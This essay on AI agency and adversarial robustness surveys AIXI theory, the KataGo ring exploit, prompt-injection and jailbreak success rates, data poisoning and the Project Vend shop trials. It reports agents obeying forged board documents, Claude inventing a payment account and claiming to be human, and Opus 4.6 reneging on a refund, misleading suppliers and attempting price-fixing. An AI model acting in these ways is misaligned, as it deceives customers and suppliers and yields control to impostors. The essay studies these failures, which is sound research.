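AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It treats every environment in E as a hypothesis and initially gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). As percepts arrive, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted them well. It then chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for every environment is impossible in general, but researchers use it as a standard for comparing other agents.

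AIXI's guarantees depend on realisability, which means that the process producing the data is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The reason is easiest to see when the agent only has to predict. Suppose a predictor mixes many hypotheses, and let w be the starting weight of one of them, μ. The probability ξ(x) that the predictor gives to a sequence x is then at least w · μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

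log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + log₂(1/w)

The left side is the predictor's total surprise over the whole sequence, measured in bits. If μ is the truth and w is 1/1000, this total is at most about 10 bits higher than it would be for a predictor that used μ from the start, however long the sequence is. The predictor's avoidable mistakes must therefore shrink toward zero. The guarantee fails if the truth is not among the hypotheses, because then it has no weight w.

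AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. This comparison doesn't fit a real AI system, which is a program running on a computer inside the world it acts on.

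### The agent's own actions as the adversary

The most direct way to model AIXI as part of its world is to have it predict actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It judges an action by predicting what would follow if the sequence continued with that action. The sceptic said that joint AIXI links his ideas about robustness.

Joint AIXI has a realisability problem that ordinary AIXI avoids. Its own actions make up half of the sequence that its hypotheses have to describe, and it chooses them by a calculation too hard for any hypothesis in its mixture to perform. None of the hypotheses can therefore be relied on to describe the whole sequence correctly. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about these actions, so they assumed the worst and treated them as if an adversary had chosen them. They don't suggest that joint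 AIXI is trying to trick itself.

Their test case is an environment that copies the agent's action. The agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its percept. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had already studied sequences like this, in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. They proved that for some choices of the odd bits, the universal predictor never becomes confident about the even ones, although they remark that any child would quickly learn the pattern.

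To build such a sequence, an adversary looks for a next bit that would keep the sequence's probability above a tiny threshold, then appends the opposite bit. Each time, this refutes the programs that predicted the bit the adversary found. Eventually neither continuation has a probability above the threshold, although the sequence so far still has a much larger one. The predictor assigns the difference to the possibility that the sequence stops there, because some of the programs in its mixture halt or get stuck. Lattimore and colleagues join many such stretches together and write every bit twice, so that the result obeys the copying rule. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor then assigns a substantial share of its probability to the sequence ending.

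Wyeth and Hutter derive from this result that, on some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI's model gives to the true sequence of percepts falls towards zero. For example, a predictor that gave the right percept a probability of 0.9 on 50 occasions, and was certain of it the rest of the time, would give the whole sequence a probability of about 0.5%, and more such occasions would lower it further. Ordinary AIXI has the copying environment among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the same sequence never falls below a fixed positive value.

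A simple correction called normalisation removes this mistake. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities, so that no probability is left for the sequence ending. If the predictor gives 0.6 to the right bit, 0.01 to the wrong bit and 0.39 to an ending, the corrected probability of the right bit is about 0.98. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the corrected predictor eventually learns any computable rule about part of a sequence, whatever the rest contains. The original predictor therefore learns which bit will come next if the sequence continues, and is wrong only about whether it will continue.

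Wyeth and Hutter use this to prove that a normalised version of joint AIXI's model learns to predict any deterministic environment in their class, even if an adversary picks every action. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with an element of chance, but this remains an open problem. The result also doesn't establish how long the learning takes, which Lattimore and colleagues left as an open question.

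Wyeth and Hutter did not show that joint AIXI fails in use, even without normalisation. They point out that its actual policy may never produce the adversarial sequences, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. In the copying environment, for example, the percept is just a reward of 0 or 1, so the best policy is to send 1 every time, and the universal predictor easily learns the resulting string of ones. Joint AIXI would run into the difficulty only if it chose one of the adversarial sequences, which no program could generate, and passed up reward again and again to do so.

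### Agents that can predict themselves

Joint AIXI can't consider an accurate hypothesis about itself, and the underlying obstacle is general. If a program looks up a prediction of its own next output and then does the opposite, any definite prediction will be wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that programs can consult about other programs, including ones that consult the same oracle. A program can ask whether the chance that some program outputs 1 is above a given threshold. The oracle answers correctly if the chance is above or below the threshold, and may answer at random if the two are equal. If the program that does the opposite asks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, the only consistent solution is that the chance is exactly one half and the oracle answers yes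 or no with equal probability.

If AIXI's hypotheses include programs that can consult a reflective oracle, AIXI itself can be such a program. Its hypotheses then cover its own behaviour, so realisability holds again, and Wyeth and Hutter note that there is no longer any reason to treat its actions as adversarial. A program can approximate a suitable oracle by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although it can't tell when they have settled.

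Other agents raise the same difficulty, since each player in a game has to predict opponents who are predicting it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that set. A player can therefore learn to predict hostile opponents as well as friendly ones. This gives limited resistance to attack, because learning takes repeated play and a swindler may need to succeed only once. The players also have to share one oracle, and it is hard to see what would fill that role between an AI system and a stranger who writes a web page.

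Kusum (2026) returned to the copying rule in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship project with Wyeth as a mentor. She proved that a universal predictor with a reflective oracle learns any computable rule about part of a sequence, even if an adversary chooses the rest and even if the rule specifies only probabilities. It remains open whether the ordinary predictor also learns rules that specify only probabilities in this setting.

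Her proof limits the adversary's effect by comparing the reflective predictor with a rival that follows the copying rule on the even bits and repeats the reflective predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. A program with the oracle can compute these forecasts, so the rival is one of the hypotheses in the mixture and has some weight w. By the inequality given earlier, the reflective predictor's total surprise over the whole sequence can exceed the rival's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Their surprise on the odd bits is equal, whatever the adversary picks, so any difference comes from the even bits. The rival has zero surprise on the even bits, so the reflective predictor's total surprise there is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence is.

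Kusum also shows that the expected number of predictions that miss by more than ε is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²), where K is the length in bits of a program describing the rule and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, the expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1 would be at most about 3,500, over an endless sequence and against any adversary. The adversary can choose which examples the predictor sees, but it can't change the rule or put false labels on the examples.

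Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also have agents predict their own actions along with their percepts. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, and reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among them, so the agent's predictions converge on the truth. Joint AIXI's learning was hard to analyse because it mixed evidence about the agent with evidence about the world. Meulemans and colleagues make use of this mixing, since an agent that knows how it behaves can predict others that resemble it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does. By the same reasoning, an agent should in principle discount a copy's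 agreement with its results.

### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent has to know to be robust. It describes the world as a network of variables, some of which cause others. A shift is an outside change to these variables, such as fixing a value, adding the same amount to every value, or swapping yes and no. A shift can also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent observes some of the variables, knows what shift has occurred, and makes one decision.

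They proved that for almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent decides optimally under every shift, one can reconstruct the whole causal network behind the outcome it cares about from its decisions. If its regret is small but not zero, one can recover an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under these shifts.

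The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1 but prevents a loss of 3 if it rains, so carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above one third. Now suppose somebody makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the agent knows this. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when p passes one sixth, its estimate r of the natural chance of rain must satisfy 1/6 + (5/6)r = 1/3, so r is 20%. Richens and Everitt do the same with mixtures of shifts across the whole network.

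Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among their examples of this type of shift. It fits in one way, because the bound on regret has to hold for every shift in the set, including one that an adversary would pick. But their shifts leave out much of what attackers do. A change can't depend on the values of other variables, whereas an attacker can wait for the right moment. The shifts also can't alter the agent's goal or interfere with its decision. Most importantly, the agent knows what has changed. An assistant that knew which paragraph of a web page an attacker had forged would have little trouble with it. Richens and Everitt note that coping with hidden shifts is harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned a causal model. But an agent that handles every known shift perfectly may still fail on a hidden one.

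These theorems give the diagnostic claim some support, but only for failures under known shifts. An agent that knows what has changed and still decides badly either lacks an accurate causal model or isn't using the one it has. But an agent with a perfect causal model can make the same bad decision if an attacker has hidden the change, so we learn much less about the agent from that failure.

The proofs also cover only decisions that don't change anything else that affects the outcome, as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. This excludes most long tasks, in which each action changes the situation for the next one, although Richens and Everitt expect that the results can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents whose actions do change their environment, and shows how to extract a model of those actions' effects from the agents' behaviour. It also proves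 that an optimal agent that looks only at immediate results doesn't need such a model, which suggests that the need for one comes from pursuing goals over several steps.

### What follows for the constitutive claim

None of these theorems proves that an agent must be adversarially robust. Richens and Everitt assume that an agent is robust and prove that it has a causal model. Even if every capable agent needs a causal model, it doesn't follow that every capable agent is robust, particularly against changes that someone has hidden from it.

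If agency means what Legg and Hutter's score measures, the strict claim that robustness is part of agency is false. No agent scores higher than AIXI, and AIXI would presumably say yes to the man with the banknotes in the thirteenth round. The sceptic could prefer a definition that requires good results against every attack in some limited set. That definition is coherent, but it makes robustness part of agency by stipulation, so he would need a separate reason to choose it.

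Kusum's proof gives him better support. The proof holds whether a stranger, chance or the agent itself selects the bits that the rule doesn't cover. An ideal predictor therefore needs the same ability to learn a rule despite its own peculiar choices as to learn it despite a stranger's, and that ability comes from being able to consider accurate hypotheses about itself. This links not fooling oneself to resisting attack, roughly as the sceptic said he saw. The link covers attackers who select the evidence but not those who forge it, for example by planting false instructions or data.

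The theorems about AIXI and its relatives also have little bearing on the informal argument that reasoning can defeat itself. AIXI weighs every hypothesis exactly, so it has no imperfect check for a search to exploit. Wyeth and Hutter say that even reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power. A reflective oracle removes an ideal agent's ignorance of itself, but an AI research assistant that accepts a flawed proof often has all the information it needs to find the flaw and overlooks it.

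## Do more capable AI systems resist manipulation better?

According to the diagnostic claim, being easy to fool is a symptom of some missing ability. If so, AI systems should become harder to fool as they become more capable. Experiments with the board game Go tested this on programs far better than any human player.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They compete for territory and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learnt by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

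In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learnt to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

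The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this trick, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and lets its opponent capture them. It lost 97% of games to the new attacker at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

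The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Its search probably helped so little because it relies on the same network that misjudges rings.

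KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training in response, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the defended version at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was training on more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and the third was a new Go program built around a different kind of network, called a transformer.

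| Program | Visits per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attackers still used rings, in slightly different shapes that a human player handles just as easily as the original. The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. One new attacker, after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against the version with nine rounds of training at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine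 rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them.

These results partly support the diagnostic claim, because KataGo's failure revealed that it could not reliably handle rings, which amateurs quickly learn to do. But this gap made little difference to ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it as a practice partner, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Anyone who concluded from the ring trick that KataGo was weak at Go would have been badly wrong.

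Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should also be an easy place to achieve robustness. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the program trains entirely against an opponent playing to beat it. However, that opponent is a copy of the program, so it may never have led the program into the positions it misjudges.

### Model size and general ability

FAR AI, which did much of the Go work, also studied language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with about ten million to more than ten billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Automated attacks searched for changes to the text that would make a model answer wrongly. Without special training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack.

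With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to become robust, and were better at applying what they had learnt to attacks they hadn't seen. But each example takes more computing power to process in a larger model, so larger models gained less robustness for each unit of computing power. Attackers succeeded more often as they used more computing power, and on every model in the study they gained more from additional computing power than defenders did. The trends didn't rule out defenders gaining the advantage at much larger model sizes.

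Size can also be a disadvantage. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), another FAR AI study, found that larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones from a small amount of corrupted training data. This is unsurprising, since a model that learns quickly will probably learn from bad examples quickly too.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at general ability instead of size. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the single number that best accounts for the differences between the models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety tests. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100%, and unrelated ones have a correlation near zero. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other, and the researchers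 treated anything below 40% as low.

Scores on robustness tests that use a fixed set of misleading sentences correlated strongly with capability, while scores on tests in which an attacker searches for a jailbreak correlated weakly. A likely reason is that the fixed sets mainly test difficult reading, which more capable models do better. Resisting a jailbreak depends more on whether a developer has trained the model to keep refusing.

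*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a 2025 public competition in which participants tried to get 22 tool-using AI agents to break their rules, such as by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. They made 1.8 million attempts across 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers then tried some of the best attacks on 19 models, and nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Resistance had only a limited correlation with model size, capability or reasoning time.

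Only about 3% of the attempts in the competition succeeded, but nearly every agent failed on most rules because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

### Reasoning time

Models that reason before they answer can spend more time on a suspicious input, so more reasoning might protect them even if greater size doesn't. In Go, more search helped slightly. The attacker that beat KataGo 97% of the time when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search per move won 82% of games at one million visits and still won 72% at ten million, about 2,400 times as much search. The last two figures are rough, because Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each setting. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on expensive home computers.

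OpenAI got more encouraging results with its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long the models reasoned about inputs that included attacks. In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, although the researchers had not trained the models against them. Longer reasoning helped much less reliably when the rules the models had to apply were ambiguous, as they often are when a request could be harmful or innocent. Some attacks also worked by interfering with the reasoning itself.

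More reasoning should help when the model already has what it needs to recognise the trick. For example, a model that knows its task is to add two numbers can notice, given time, that an instruction to answer 7 is irrelevant. But if a model lacks the relevant concept, as KataGo did, or if nobody has settled what the right answer is, it can reason for much longer and still be wrong.

Later results from Anthropic show that reasoning does not always protect a model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports tests of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, as an agent operating a web browser. With extra safeguards on, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts when the model used extended reasoning, and in none of the 129 test environments when it did not. The difference is small and could have several causes, but it is in the opposite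 direction from OpenAI's result.

### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish attack results in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. Many use tests from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. The attacks labeled "indirect" prompt injection in its benchmark are called prompt injection here. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of Gray Swan's competitions. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

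Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures as 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, with the model's safeguards in place. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

- for ten attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10, or about 38%
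- for 100 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100, or about 99%

The reported rate for 100 attempts is much lower than 99%, so the model must resist nearly every attempt in some scenarios and fail fairly easily in others. Competing models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

By July 2026 the rates were much lower, at least for Anthropic's models. The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced these Gray Swan results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). They give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

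| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single hijacking attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more advanced than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced, but hardly any harder to hijack.

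OpenAI's next flagship did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 attacks from its competitions in the first part of 2026. The results in the table come from a different set of attacks, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol's rate there is 20.0% and why Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

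Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model's results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every reported prompt-injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Gray Swan also began publishing comparisons that it funds itself. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a late-2026 TechCrunch report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, 2.3% across 15 attacks, and the Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally did worse than closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

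An agent's working environment and safeguards can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 manipulation attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. They helped far more when Opus 4.8 worked as a browser agent, reducing the success rate of a single attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%.

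The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. That result is compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 2%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what an agent will meet. An attacker will look for weak spots rather than sample fairly. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

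### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks need separate treatment because they concern what a model is willing to do for its own user. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the filters it adds for the public. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs had produced to get past earlier GPT models. In another, the attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests.

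The fixed test somewhat favours Astra, since OpenAI chose prompts designed to work on Astra's predecessors. The multi-turn test is better evidence of general improvement, because it used attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training and that differed a good deal from the training attackers.

The improvement did not continue automatically in the next generation. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called one of its most capable models for cybersecurity work. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had changed the model's refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance." The more capable model was therefore easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, at least until OpenAI changed those boundaries.

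Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a model's resistance to prompt injections doesn't always match its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, yet it was at least as good as Opus 5 at resisting injections. With the safeguards in place, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity, but that result reflects the whole product, including its filters, and is only weak evidence about the model's own judgement.

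### Why the measurements disagree

Some studies find that more capable AI systems resist manipulation better and others find almost no connection, largely because they measure different things. One difference is whether the attacker adapts. KataGo's developers made the Go program nearly immune to the previous year's attacker, but it then lost about half its games to an attacker that had been trained further. Most published success rates for prompt injection come from attacks collected before the model's release, so they resemble the easier test, against the old attacker.

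OpenAI's results for Astra suggest how large the effect could be. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in its own injection tests. In those tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, about an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside the company, the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. Allowing 15 attempts instead of one explains only a little of the difference. Astra clearly learnt something that helps against unfamiliar attacks, but the tests most like its training overstate its improvement.

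The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the other two were slightly more resistant in OpenAI's tests, with rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Gray Swan's test, they were less resistant than Sol. Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that capability helps or hurts resistance, depending on which test it was.

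How two models compare can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time in every scenario, while another fails 50% of the time in one scenario out of 50 and never in the rest. With one attempt per scenario, both have an average failure rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the first will have failed at least once in about 63% of scenarios, and the second in only 2%.

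Whether more capable models resist manipulation better also depends on the type of attack. FAR AI's automated attackers altered text to cause classification errors, OpenAI's study of reasoning included many tasks with a clear right answer, and people in the 2025 competition tried to get agents to break rules during realistic work. A model can improve at noticing irrelevant sentences without getting better at judging whether an email from a supposed manager is authentic.

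### How strong the link is

Capability and resistance to attack are loosely linked. Larger models learn more from adversarial training, and reasoning sometimes helps a model spot a trick. But developers can make a model much more capable without making it much harder to manipulate, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Capability alone also can't explain why attack success rates ranged from 2.3% to 94.3% in Gray Swan's later comparison, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had very high rates only a year earlier despite being highly capable.

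Capability and resistance to manipulation do seem to be improving together among developers who work hard on the problem. Their newest models are both the most capable and among the hardest to hijack. It is difficult to say how much of this resistance comes from capability, because Anthropic and OpenAI improved both at the same time, and OpenAI attributes Astra's gains largely to targeted training. We therefore can't conclude from a fall in injection rates between generations that greater general ability caused it.

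If capability and resistance to manipulation were independent, we would learn nothing about a system's deeper abilities from a successful attack, and the claim that such attacks reveal deeper defects would be false. If the two are only loosely linked, the claim is true but weak. In late 2025 even the best models usually failed if an attacker had 100 attempts, so we could hardly use such a failure to tell a deeply defective system from a sound one.

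Convergence would make a failure stronger evidence that a system is defective. Suppose that sound and deeply defective systems are equally common, and that deeply defective systems fall for at least one of 15 attacks 94% of the time. If sound systems do so 20% of the time, a failure raises the chance that a system is defective from 50% to about 82%. If they do so only 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 98%.

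This calculation assumes that only a deep defect separates the two groups, but the evidence suggests otherwise. A system may also fail because its developer spent little on adversarial training. As successful attacks on the best-defended models become rarer, a successful attack may reflect the developer's priorities more than the model's ability to reason or plan. Likewise, a low rate of successful injections may only mean that training has stopped these attacks without fixing the underlying defect.

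Some evidence also suggests that no single ability prevents every kind of robustness failure. Gray Swan separately ranks models on how well they avoid reward hacking, and OpenAI and Anthropic models take the first seven places. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model at resisting injections, is not among them. Resisting injected instructions and not cheating on tests appear to be at least partly separate abilities, so a failure at one is a poor guide to the other.

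## How have the tests of agency named in the dispute turned out?

The sceptic judged agency by whole jobs, such as running a shop, finishing a video game or completing a long piece of software work. He thought an AI system's agency was limited by the first task at which it fails completely, so in his view a system that programs superbly but can't run a shop still lacks something important. The shop is the only one of these tests in which other people routinely try to outwit the agent.

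### The office shop

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet where customers paid. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up the trial with Anthropic and supplied the human labour. Claude could search the web, keep notes, set prices, order stock and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and some enjoyed testing what Claude would let them do.

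Anthropic's *Project Vend: Can Claude run a small shop?* (2025) reports that the business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 at the end. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for one, others followed, and Claude bought a stock and offered them for less than it had paid.

Several failures involved no pressure from customers. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, and Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told people to send payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The missed sale looks like poor agency, or perhaps indifference to profit. The invented account and the claim to be a person are failures of self-verification, because Claude made things up and then acted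 on them.

Customers did cause the trouble with discounts, by talking Claude into issuing many discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving some goods away. When an employee asked whether a staff discount made sense given that almost every customer worked there, Claude called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the discounts, but it began offering them again within days.

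This episode is the best evidence for the questioner's view that Claude made bad financial decisions more or less knowingly. Claude could see what was wrong with the discount when someone asked about it, so it wasn't simply ignorant. But it also failed to stick to its own plan, which is part of agency as defined here. Weak motivation and poor agency are hard to tell apart in such a case. The sceptic had made the same point in the thread, writing that a model with no lasting motivation lacks both agency and alignment.

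Claude refused employees who asked for dangerous goods or for instructions on making harmful substances, as Anthropic had trained it to do. But Anthropic had also trained it to be helpful, and a request for a discount looks like an opportunity to help. Anthropic suspected that the training in helpfulness had made Claude too willing to do what customers asked.

### Better models and more paperwork

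Anthropic continued the trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and described the results in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). The shop expanded to other offices and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic had also given Claude better tools for searching the web and for tracking customers, stock and costs, and required it to follow procedures such as researching a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Anthropic thought these procedures had made a large difference. Because several things changed at once, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

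A procedure like this imposes a check that Claude had failed to make on its own. Claude is no harder to persuade, but it no longer sets a price directly in response to a customer's enthusiasm. Human businesses use the same remedy, and few people would deny that a shop assistant is an agent just because they have to look up what an item costs.

Anthropic also gave Claude a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to keep the business profitable. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds and store credits rose and largely replaced them. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so they probably shared a tendency to please people too readily.

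The newer shopkeeper could still make naive decisions. It favored a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Most human shopkeepers wouldn't know that either. The agent also accepted a claim that a vote had made one of the employees its chief executive. This was a failure to resist attack, because the agent had no good evidence of who was entitled to give it orders.

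### Journalists as customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025, as Joanna Stern described in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025). One reporter sent more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then made everything free. Colleagues got it to order a PlayStation and a live fish. When Anthropic added a more capable model and an AI manager, the journalists forged board meeting documents suspending the manager's powers, and the agents complied.

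This was much closer to an adversarial test than the one in Anthropic's own office, because dozens of people were competing to break the shop and could keep trying. The shop's losses are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do with ordinary customers. But they show that resistance to attack is part of competence in some jobs, because shopkeepers normally face customers who want something for nothing and must cope with them to stay in business.

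This result somewhat supports the constitutive claim when it is read as a claim of degree. It supports the requirement claim much less, because an agent can design and run experiments without bargaining with anyone.

### Simulated shops

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the test, called Vending-Bench. In its second edition, a model starts with $500, runs a vending business for a simulated year, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to overcharge it, and deal with late deliveries and complaints. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

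Opus 4.6 was also much less kind than the shopkeeper in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, misled suppliers to get better prices, and tried to fix prices with competitors in a multiplayer version of the game. Training Claude to be helpful had not removed its ability to drive a hard bargain, and a different instruction brought that ability out, at least in this newer model.

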